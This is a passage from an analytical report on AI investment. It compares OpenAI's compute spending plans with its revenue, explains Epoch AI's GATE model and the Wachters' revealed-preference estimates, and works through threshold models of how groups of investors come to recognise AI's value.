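A company can sign a new contract in weeks but may need years to get out of a non-cancellable one, so λ should be smaller when spending is above the desired level than when it is below. A model with the same λ in both directions would make spending fall too quickly in a bust.

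### OpenAI: plans that move without revenue

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and its own statements. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company presentation from July 2026 projects about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. That averages about $170 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's annualised revenue of around $50 billion in November.

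The same presentation shows revenue growing from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If it grows at a steady rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion. OpenAI would then spend more on computing and infrastructure alone than it earned in total. It can plan this only because partners will finance much of the construction. OpenAI still projects that it will burn through $278 billion of its own cash over the period.

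AIStockWire counts both companies' signed contracts at face value and gets $730 billion for OpenAI, about 15 times its annualised revenue, and $672 billion for Anthropic, about 10 times. OpenAI, which is growing more slowly, has therefore committed more relative to its revenue. If both companies applied the same multiple and adjusted at the same speed, the slower-growing one would indeed have the higher ratio of spending to revenue. But OpenAI has also had more time to sign contracts, and some of the totals are upper limits that it may never reach.

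OpenAI's spending plans have changed several times, and the changes haven't followed its revenue. Futurism reported that in February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, less than half of the $1.4 trillion it had announced earlier. The cut is smaller than it looks, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the $1.4 trillion as spread over eight years. Revenue can't explain the cut, since revenue in 2025 had beaten the company's own target. But investors had become uneasy about how much technology companies were planning to spend.

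OpenAI shrank its spending plan after a good year for revenue, then enlarged it after disappointing news about users. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* that by April OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and people were asking whether its revenue could keep up with its plans. In July it raised the projection to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. The presentation with the $856 billion figure is also from July, though that figure may include infrastructure that the February figure left out.

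A clearer slowdown came in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts annualised revenue at the end of November at about the same level as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. Yet OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had forecast.

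Outside investors have been quicker to pull back. In February, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that they had committed $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. By the end of October, OpenAI had cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). In December it was still struggling to raise even that. Nvidia also cut a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*), but it did so in August, before revenue stalled.

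Two flat months are too few to show whether slower revenue leads to lower spending. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at its present rate of cash burn, so it doesn't have to cut spending soon. Partial adjustment also predicts that spending can keep rising after revenue stalls, which makes the rule hard to refute over a few quarters. The changes of plan earlier in the year are stronger evidence against the rule, because they suggest that OpenAI's spending depends at least as much on what it and its funders believe about the future as on what customers pay today.

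### Which evidence of value?

A rule that ties spending to demonstrated value needs a measure of value, and the choice of measure can shift the spending response by years.

Revenue is already in dollars, but it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and customers presumably valued the work no less at the lower price. Companies also calculate annualised revenue in different ways. They usually take the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day and extend it to a year, but Landymore reports that OpenAI also adds a projection of how much customers will use its products, so a rule based on its figure would partly follow a forecast.

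Spending that follows revenue would lag behind the value that AI could create. If revenue is a fraction c of that value, and both grow at rate g, the lag is ln(1/c)/g years. Davidson's wake-up threshold corresponds to work he valued at about $3 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion, or 4% of that. If AI could already do $3 trillion of work a year, but spending responded only when the two companies' revenue reached that level, the response would come about three years later with growth at 100% a year, and more than six years later with growth at 50%. Other companies sell AI too, so the true delay would be somewhat shorter.

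Spending would respond even later if it followed measured productivity. Firms first have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and then the gains have to be large enough to show up in national statistics. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995. For AI, the asset manager PIMCO estimated that $200 billion of spending on servers would provide enough capacity for 4.9 billion monthly users, who at $20 a month each would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. If all of that came from savings on labour, the share of US income that goes to workers would have to fall by four percentage points. It fell by five points over the decade from 2000 to 2010, when manufacturing moved abroad. An investor who waited for AI to produce such a shift before paying for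 the servers would miss most of the boom.

Benchmark results, meaning scores on standard tests of AI systems, are available the day a model comes out, before it has earned anything. Spending that followed them would respond much sooner than spending that followed revenue. But a given gain in test scores has no fixed dollar value. A ten-point gain may open up a new market or make no difference to any customer, so investors would have to guess the value of each improvement and keep revising the guess as sales came in.

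Demonstrations can come earlier still, because a developer can show investors a system that it hasn't released. They were Davidson's reason for expecting recognition to come before revenue. But demonstrations are occasional and vivid, and different people see them at different times, so a rule that tied spending to them would produce sudden changes in spending by particular funders more often than a smooth rise.

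## What if investors act on expectations instead of waiting for proof?

Revenue, productivity and test scores all measure AI that already exists. Investors can also spend based on what they expect AI to do later, and they have a reason to, because data centres take time to build. If revenue grows 2.7-fold a year and a data centre takes two years to build, demand when it opens will be about 7.3 times what it was when the owner ordered it. A company that foresaw this growth would build for the later demand, and its spending would look reckless to anyone who compared it with the company's current revenue.

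Investors with accurate expectations have no moment of recognition. They learn nothing new when revenue arrives on schedule, so they have reason to change their plans only when something surprises them.

### How GATE chooses investment

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, assumes perfect foresight. In place of companies and investors, it has a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, running the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computing hardware, research on chips and research on algorithms. The planner also divides computing power between training AI systems and running them.

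The aim is to maximise the household's satisfaction over all future years:

∫ exp(−(β − n)t) × u(c(t)) dt, where u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, n is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The function u converts consumption into satisfaction. With the default η of 1.45, someone twice as rich gains 37% as much satisfaction from an extra dollar, so the planner is less willing to make people today poorer to enrich their much wealthier descendants.

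Money spent on chips and research increases effective compute. Bigger training runs raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Output grows, which leaves more to invest the following year. As in Davidson's model, the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily with each order of magnitude of effective compute. The planner knows this relationship from the start, including how much effective compute it will take to automate every task. The software starts with a guess at 160 years of decisions and adjusts them until it can't find an improvement.

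Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. Let x be the computing power bought in a year as a fraction of what already exists. The planner then has to pay the normal price multiplied by

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where a sets how soon bottlenecks appear and χ (chi) how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. Suppose that a is one year and χ is 3. Buying a tenth of the existing stock then costs 10% more than the normal price, buying as much as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying three times as much costs 7 times. Starting early and building steadily is therefore cheaper than rushing later, even though about 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

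In *GATE*, most of the investment comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner is paying for automation that is still years away. The simulation starts with the chips and factories of 2025 and gives them to a planner who, unlike the real investors who built them, knows exactly how AI will develop. Spending therefore jumps at the very beginning. In effect, the planner recognises AI on the first day, so no later change of mind speeds up spending.

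### The $25 trillion puzzle

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, the planner immediately put 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, gave the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They contrasted this with the $500 billion over four years announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Even today's capital expenditure of nearly $1 trillion a year is only about a twenty-fifth of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

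The figure is so high because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that every year, so the planner will pay a great deal to get it sooner.

Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons why real investors spend so much less. One is that AI developers keep only a fraction of the benefits of their research, so they do less of it than is best for society. An optional part of GATE represents this by making the planner undervalue research. Even when the planner counts only a tenth of the effect of research, investment in 2025 barely changes.

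But this test is narrow because the adjustment applies only to research and leaves the apparent return on chips unchanged. Davidson's worry that competition would pass the gains on to customers also applies to spending on chips. GATE can't represent this problem because it has no competing firms, so underinvestment could explain much more of the gap than the test suggests.

Uncertainty makes a bigger difference. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume equal chances that AI could eventually do every task or would get stuck at 30% of them. Together with the undervaluing of research, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. They also suggest that investors may fear regulation or punitive taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, dislike bets with unknown odds, or simply copy one another. They can't tell which reason matters most, and they accept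 that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see.

### Uncertainty brings recognition back

With the uncertainty option, the planner considers several possible relationships between effective compute and automation. They are identical up to a point, after which the false ones level off. While they are identical, AI progress fits them all equally well, so the planner learns nothing about which is true. Once AI passes the level where one of them should have levelled off, the planner rules it out and raises the probability of the others in proportion.

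In Potlogea and Ho's example, the planner's probability of full automation stays at 50% until AI can do 30% of tasks, then jumps to 100%. Because the planner is the only investor, this is a single switch. But suppose the planner starts with five equally likely possibilities: AI gets stuck at a ceiling of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of tasks, or doesn't get stuck at all. As AI passes each ceiling, the probability of full automation rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%, which is much closer to gradual recognition. How suddenly the planner recognises AI's value therefore depends on how many possible ceilings the modeller includes.

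Recognition also matters less here than in the Full Takeoff Model, because the planner already spends about 15% of world output on AI when full automation has only about a 50% chance of happening. Some of that spending goes to training larger systems, which is the only way the planner can find out whether AI will get stuck.

In Epoch AI's simulations of this option, AI always turns out to be capable of full automation. Doubt can delay the planner's investment, but the simulations never include a case where the planner spends trillions on AI that stalls.

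### Late recognition or a faulty model?

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they note that AI's harms might justify holding back. If they are right, part of the $25 trillion measures how much recognition is still to come.

But most of the gap probably comes from the model. With its default settings, GATE forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same assumptions about AI's returns produce both the growth and the investment forecasts, so it is hard to reject the first and still trust the second. Actual growth can't show whether the model is right, because nobody made the investment that its growth forecast depends on.

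Epoch AI attributes part of the unrealistic investment to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. The cost of rapid expansion is also very uncertain. With the values in the example above, a planner who already buys as much computing power each year as existed before would get less than five times as many chips by spending 25 times more. The real world therefore looks further behind in dollars than in chips. Finally, the planner can order everyone to consume less and put the savings into AI, whereas a company has to borrow the money or persuade shareholders to provide it.

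The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without comparable growth in the whole economy. Adding either, however, could make investment look even more worthwhile. Investors may well have undervalued AI in 2025, but GATE's gap is a poor estimate of how much.

### Working backwards from spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer managers' beliefs about AI from their investment, the reverse of GATE's approach, which starts with beliefs. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, calculate how much productivity managers must expect from AI for their spending to make sense. Economists call this method revealed preference.

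They use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It comes to $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027, although the figures for 2026 are forecasts and those for 2027 are the Wachters' own estimates. The AI sector in their model produces output Y from capital K and productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

with α equal to a third. Firms add capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover the return that investors require, r, and depreciation, δ:

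α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

If r and δ stay the same, so does the ratio of z to K. When productivity rises by a factor of B, firms therefore want B times as much capital, so the Wachters can estimate B without knowing what return investors require, provided that return stayed the same.

Next they need the capital that firms had before the boom. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. The Wachters assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the capital wears out each year, which gives an initial stock of $620 billion. Over the next four years of investment, firms have to replace the first year's wear, expand the stock from 620 to 620B, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the other three years:

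2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25B)

B = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

The spending therefore makes sense if managers believe that productivity in their AI business has risen by a factor of about 2.7. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter stresses that this increase applies only to AI capital. The AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity has a much smaller effect on the whole economy.

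The formula matches total spending over the four years but not its timing. It assumes that firms do all their catching up in the first year:

| Year | Investment implied by the formula | Actual or projected investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,202 billion | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $417 billion | $381 billion |
| 2026 | $417 billion | $755 billion |
| 2027 | $417 billion | $1,090 billion |

Economists usually fix this kind of problem by assuming that rapid expansion is expensive, as GATE does. The Wachters point out that this wouldn't work here, because after a single boom investment would still start high and then fall, whereas actual spending has accelerated. They suspect that manufacturing lead times and power supply help explain the difference, and leave the question for future research. Another possibility is that managers raised their estimates of AI's value several times, which would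 make recognition gradual. A formula that uses only the four-year total can't distinguish between these explanations.

Timing also affects the estimate. If the capital stock is tracked year by year with the same depreciation, it grows from $620 billion to about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, a factor of 3.5. In slides on the paper, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for late catch-up. But if only 15% of the capital wears out each year, the original formula gives a factor of 2.2.

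### Booms still to come

The Wachters assume that another boom as large as the one before 2024 has a 50% chance of happening in 2029, and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

| Further booms | Probability | Total rise in AI productivity | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 39% |

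The 50% is an assumption. Jessica Wachter explains that nobody knows whether another boom is coming, and that a coin toss is the best way to model complete ignorance. The siblings limit the coin tosses to two years partly because a 50% chance every year for ever would make the value of AI companies infinite. After 2030 they use 4% a year. They infer from share prices that dividends will grow by about 7% a year in the long run, and each boom in their model raises productivity by 169%, so a yearly probability of 4% would produce that growth on average. This calculation treats dividend growth across the whole market as growth in the AI sector.

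The investment data therefore determine only the size of the first boom. Most of the range from 5% to 58% comes from assuming that later booms will be just as large and that each has an even chance of happening.

### Sudden spending without late recognition

In the Wachters' model, firms know how productive AI is and how likely another boom is, and they respond as soon as either changes. In 2028 the chance of a boom in the following year rises from almost nothing to 50%. This alone makes firms want 78% more capital, before AI has improved. If they could expand without friction, they would invest $1,715 billion that year. In 2029 they would invest $5,758 billion if the boom arrived and $741 billion if it didn't. To get more realistic investment paths, the Wachters have firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. This is the partial adjustment described earlier,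 applied to capital instead of spending.

None of these jumps involves anyone being slow to recognise AI's value. In Davidson's model, AI improves smoothly and people's beliefs catch up suddenly, whereas in the Wachters' model productivity itself jumps and spending follows at once. Either model could produce the spending record of these five companies, which was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023 and then rose by 51% in 2024. Jessica Wachter describes the companies as catching up with a productivity boom that has, in essence, already happened. Davidson might reply that they were belatedly recognising progress that had been under way for years.

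Deciding between them would require a measure of AI's productivity that doesn't depend on spending, but the Wachters acknowledge that the boom hasn't yet appeared in productivity data. Smooth progress on technical tests wouldn't settle the question either, because a small improvement in reliability can make many people willing to pay for a product that nobody wanted before.

A fall in spending would be just as ambiguous. If no further booms arrive, investment in the Wachters' model eventually settles at $441 billion a year, 60% below the estimate for 2027. Firms would have been right about AI and would spend less only because they had finished catching up, but an outside observer could easily mistake the fall for investors losing faith.

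The model does contain one abrupt change in beliefs. Until 2028, nobody expects the period of coin tosses, an assumption the Wachters admit is unrealistic. If firms expected the coin tosses, some of their spending before 2028 would be preparation for later booms, and the first boom would be smaller than 2.7.

### Rivalry and bubbles

The main objection to GATE is that nobody has anything like the planner's foresight. The Wachters assume less foresight, but they still assume that the companies' plans rest on sound expectations. If those expectations are unsound, the factor of 2.7 measures something other than AI's value.

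Rivalry could inflate the estimated productivity factor even if every manager were right about the technology. Suppose five equal companies each build enough capacity to serve 30% of the market. Together they have built for 150% of it, so at least some will serve less than they planned. Capital would be 1.5 times what forecasts adding up to 100% could justify, and the true productivity factor would be 1.8 instead of 2.7. The Wachters discuss this problem and repeat the calculation for each company, which gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These factors show that every company is spending heavily, but they don't rule out rivalry, because building extra capacity to keep customers away from a rival also raises a company's factor.

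Managers could also be too optimistic about AI itself. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom the Wachters cite, estimated from the tasks AI can do that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Even the Wachters' lowest scenario adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The companies may know something that Acemoglu's method missed, or they may be repeating the mistake of the late 1990s, when telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. A listener on the Capitol Forum call also raised the possibility that companies take bigger risks because they expect the government to rescue them. Jessica Wachter confirmed that the model leaves this out.

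In response to the comparison with the 1990s, she says that share prices are less out of line with earnings than they were then, and that the fibre-optic cable laid then did eventually become useful. The second point is a good reason not to regard overbuilding as pure waste, but it doesn't support the method, because investors who are right only after losing their money did not have sound expectations when they spent it. The Wachters accept in their slides that if managers are too optimistic, the true gain in productivity is smaller than their estimate.

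*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), a newer paper, models how mistaken optimism could move an economy to a much larger stock of capital, a transition that investors with accurate beliefs would never make. Investors start out too optimistic about the return on AI capital and correct their estimate as results come in. While the optimism lasts, high valuations encourage them to build. AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and in the long run these extra savings lower interest rates enough to make the larger stock worth keeping. If investors build enough before they are disappointed, valuations fall but the capital remains. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it started.

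Caballero offers this as a mechanism and doesn't estimate how over-optimistic investors are today. The investors in his model all share the same belief, so they lose their optimism together. But if he is right, even a permanent rise in AI capital wouldn't prove that investors had judged AI correctly. Chips bought in a bubble train AI systems as well as any others, so for forecasts of AI progress, investors' mistakes would matter mainly through how long the boom lasts.

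## How do gradual and staggered recognition change the spending path?

A forecast of AI progress needs a path for investors' spending, whatever persuades them and whether or not they are right. Growth in spending can speed up all at once, gradually, or in several steps as different groups join in. The worked examples below show when the difference matters, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

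### The area under the growth curve

A year of growth at a continuous rate g adds g to the natural logarithm of spending. The logarithm at any date is therefore its starting value plus the running total of growth rates since then:

ln S(t) = ln S(0) + ∫ g(u) du, from u = 0 to u = t

The integral of the growth rate is the area under its curve over time, and it equals the change in the logarithm of spending. Two paths that start at the same level of spending and have the same area under their growth curves therefore end at the same level, even if they differ in between. For example, with continuous compounding, four years of growth at 30% a year add 1.2 to the logarithm of spending, as do two years of no growth followed by two years at 60%, so both paths multiply spending by 3.3.

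Suppose that spending on the largest training run grows at 22% a year before recognition and at 97% after it. Both rates come from the *Takeoff speeds report*, but Davidson uses 22% for a late period when the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's computation, so pairing them is only for illustration. Growth rises from 22% to 97% in year 0 under a single switch, and evenly over four years under a gradual response. The table shows spending in billions of dollars, starting from $1 billion two years before the switch.

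| Year | Single switch in year 0 | Gradual rise from year −2 to year 2 | Gradual rise from year 0 to year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 16.8 |

If the midpoint of the rise in the growth rate falls on the switch date, spending at that date is 45% higher than under the single switch. The extra growth before that date is the area of a triangle two years wide and 0.375 high, which is 0.375, and exp(0.375) is 1.45. Over the next two years growth is slower than under the switch, and the growth lost equals the earlier gain, so the two paths meet in year 2 and stay together.

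If the rise only begins on the switch date, the missing area is a triangle four years wide and 0.75 high. Its area is 1.5, so spending ends up lower by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. A single switch in year 2 would give the same final spending. A rise that finished on the switch date would instead leave spending higher by the same factor.

The effect of gradual recognition on spending depends on when recognition starts. Scott Alexander's objection to the Full Takeoff Model was that recognition had already begun, which means more spending than under a later switch. If boards and ministries instead take years to react after AI passes the threshold, recognition is also gradual, but spending is lower than if they all reacted at once.

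Any gradual or staggered rise from one growth rate to another eventually takes spending to the same level as a single switch on the average date of the increases, weighted by their size. If growth rises by 25 percentage points in each of years 0, 1 and 5, spending ends up where a single 75-point rise in year 2 would have taken it. To test the effect of the shape of the rise alone, a modeller should keep this average date fixed. Otherwise the test mostly measures the effect of moving recognition earlier or later.

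Even with the same average date, a very slow rise in the growth rate can temporarily put spending well above the single-switch path. If the growth rate rises evenly, the gap in the logarithm of spending is largest at the midpoint, where it equals one eighth of the change in growth rate multiplied by the length of the rise. Over ten years instead of four, that gap would be 0.94, making spending 2.6 times as high as on the single-switch path. Total spending to date is also higher on the gradual path, by about 10% at year 2 in the four-year example, which would help where progress depends on accumulated spending, as it does in chip research.

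If the largest run's share of the world's computation has a ceiling, gradual recognition lowers spending only temporarily compared with a single switch. Suppose the fast growth rate lasts only until that share has risen tenfold. The share reaches its ceiling in about three years if growth switches to the fast rate in year 0, and in about five if growth starts to rise gradually in year 0. The gap between the two paths peaks at a factor of about four and then closes, because both end up with the same share of the same supply.

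The switch also looks less sharp in the world's stock of chips, because the stock lags behind production just as accumulated research lags behind yearly budgets. If chips never wore out and growth in production jumped from 20% to 60%, the stock's growth rate would take 2.3 years to get halfway from the old rate to the new one.

### Adding up groups that move at different dates

Staggered recognition needs a separate path for each group of spenders. If group i starts with spending Sᵢ(0) and recognises AI's value at date Tᵢ, total spending is

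S(t) = Σ Sᵢ(0) × exp(slow rate × min(t, Tᵢ) + fast rate × max(0, t − Tᵢ))

The first term in the brackets covers growth before the group's own switch, and the second covers growth after it.

Suppose one group accounts for 70% of spending and moves from 20% to 60% growth in year 0. A group with 20% of spending makes the same move in year 2, and a group with the remaining 10% does so in year 5. By year 5, spending has grown 20.1-fold in the largest group, 9.0-fold in the middle one and 2.7-fold in the smallest. The groups then spend 14.06, 1.81 and 0.27 times the original total, or 16.1 times combined.

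| Pattern of recognition | Growth in total spending by year 5 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in year 0 | 20.1-fold |
| 70% in year 0, 20% in year 2, 10% in year 5 | 16.1-fold |
| Everyone at the weighted average date, year 0.9 | 14.0-fold |
| 10% in year 0, 20% in year 2, 70% in year 5 | 5.7-fold |

The average date, which worked for a single path, is too late here because groups that move early grow faster and come to make up more of the total. Their dates should therefore count for more than their original shares suggest. In this example the staggered path is equivalent to a single switch about six and a half months after the largest group moves.

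Total spending grows at the average of the groups' growth rates, weighted by each group's current spending. Growth in the total jumps from 20% to 48% in year 0, when the largest group recognises AI, drifts up to 54% by year 2, and then rises to 58% when the middle group does the same. When the last group, which had a tenth of the original spending, follows in year 5, growth in the total rises by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake this staggered recognition for a single switch in year 0, because the only big change happens then.

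Spending growth depends far more on who moves first than on how far apart the dates are. Reversing the order, so that the smallest group leads and the largest comes last, cuts growth over the five years from 16.1-fold to 5.7-fold. A single-switch model may therefore work well when a few dominant companies move first, but badly when the first movers are small.

All this assumes that late groups expand from what they already spend on AI. But a government could instead move money from defence or borrow it. Suppose the last group switches in year 5 with a new budget as large as everyone else's spending combined. Total spending immediately doubles, equivalent to about 14 months of growth at 60%, and reaches 31.7 times its original level. That is higher than if everyone had switched in year 0 without any new money. Governments' small current spending on AI is therefore a poor reason to leave them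 out of a forecast.

Such a sum also requires each group to spend separate money. If an investor funds an AI company, the AI company pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips, adding all three payments would count the same dollar three times. The formula also treats each group's recognition date as fixed, although groups that depend on one another's money are unlikely to decide independently.

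### When one group's decision brings in the next

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models people who wait for others to act first. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. The threshold depends on the person's situation as well as on the influence of others, so someone with more to gain will join when fewer others have.

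In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, so this small difference between the crowds would cut the number of rioters from 100 to one.

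More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined after t rounds. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r = F(r), because everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached is already taking part.

In the 100-person example, only one person joins per round, so the full riot is still staggered. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. In his equation, participation stops at about 4% if the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, but almost everyone joins if it is 13. In the second case, the share rises to 16% over the first eight rounds, then to 23%, 45% and 94% in the next three. The slightly wider spread creates a few more people willing to start, just enough to bring in the large group near the average. Granovetter put the tipping point at a standard deviation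 of about 12.2 percentage points.

Whether staggered recognition looks like a single switch depends on how long each round of decisions lasts. If spenders reconsider every quarter, most join within three rounds, or nine months, and yearly figures show one sudden jump. If they have to wait for annual budgets, the same three rounds take three years. Forecasters therefore need to know how quickly groups react as well as how reluctant they are.

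Differences in people's attitudes can slow adoption or speed it up. Fibich and Golan, in *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers*, study the Bass model, in which people may adopt a product unprompted or under the influence of others who have it. When everyone can influence everyone else, variation in just one of these tendencies always slows adoption compared with a uniform population, but variation in both can speed it up. Recognition could therefore spread faster or slower in a staggered model than in a model with one typical spender, depending on whether the groups most eager to start are also easily influenced.

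There is some evidence from a very different field that thresholds can predict behaviour. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used women's characteristics in 18 villages to estimate their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods, but below that it did worse. Some of the characteristics may themselves have been results of adoption, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. There is only one AI boom to study, so nobody can estimate thresholds from one boom and test them on another.

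### Rivalry among a few large spenders

An AI company has good reason to wait for its rivals to build, because if it builds alone it risks paying for capacity nobody wants. Once they build, it may lose customers, researchers and access to chips if it stays out. In an example with five companies of equal size, the first switches to fast spending on its own, and the others switch once 1, 2, 3 and 4 rivals have done so. If each reacts within a quarter, all five are spending at the fast rate a year after the first one switches. If the second company needs two rivals instead of one, no other company follows the first.

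Some rivals influence an AI developer more than others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join a riot once 50% of the crowd is rioting. He sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100, so he would normally stay out. But 15 of the 20 people he knows are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. He therefore perceives the proportion as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Similarly, an AI developer may care much more about its closest competitor than about the average company, so that competitor's announcement alone might be enough to make it act.

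Spending also differs from a riot because the participants grow. Suppose groups respond to the share of spending that comes from those already growing at the fast rate, which is 60% against 20% for everyone else. Pioneers who start with 10% of spending will have half of it after five and a half years, even if nobody joins them. Any group with a threshold of 50% will then switch to the fast rate. The spread of fast growth can therefore seem to stall and then restart without any news about AI, provided the pioneers can afford to keep increasing their spending for that long.

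The small number of companies makes such processes hard to predict. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) allows for people who sometimes act before their threshold or fail to act after it. It simulates groups of 100 near Granovetter's tipping point. With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With an average error rate of about 3%, all of them did so within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early by chance and filled each gap between thresholds. In groups of ten, however, the results were almost as unpredictable as with strict thresholds, because small groups have larger gaps and fewer people who might fill them.

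Two companies account for nearly nine tenths of signed contracts for AI computing, so the small groups are the better comparison. With so few companies, a forecaster can't count on individual quirks to average out as they would among thousands of firms. One unusually bold chief executive could set off a surge that a forecast based on average attitudes would miss, and one unusually cautious company in the wrong place could delay it for years.

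A near-simultaneous surge also isn't proof that everyone came to believe in AI at once. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong and didn't particularly want to do it, but feared losing face if they refused. A company that doubts AI's value might likewise spend heavily because its rivals do. It would buy the same chips as a company that believes in AI, but its higher spending wouldn't reflect recognition.

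The opposite mistake is to infer influence when companies are only reacting to the same news. In an example Granovetter takes from Max Weber, people put up their umbrellas at the same time when it starts to rain, without copying one another. Several companies might likewise raise their budgets in the same month because they all saw the same demonstration. If hardly any company's decision depends on what others do, thresholds add nothing to the forecast.

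Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, looks for ways to use the shape of the adoption curve to distinguish between such explanations. The working-paper version describes three: people adopt after contact with someone who already has, once enough others have, or once the results of earlier adopters convince them. Each produces a different pattern in total adoption over time, so enough aggregate data could in principle show which is more plausible. A few years of accounts from a handful of AI companies is probably too little. Records of what boards discussed before approving their budgets would be more useful.

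### How recognition can reverse

In Granovetter's basic model, as in the Full Takeoff Model, nobody who has joined ever leaves. But he notes that departures can spread too. Suppose people in the 100-person crowd go home as soon as they see fewer fellow rioters than they needed to join. If the person with threshold 99 leaves, nobody follows. If the person with threshold 50 leaves, the one with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and goes home, followed by those with thresholds 98, 97 and so on, until 50 people remain. If the instigator leaves, everyone else eventually goes home too.

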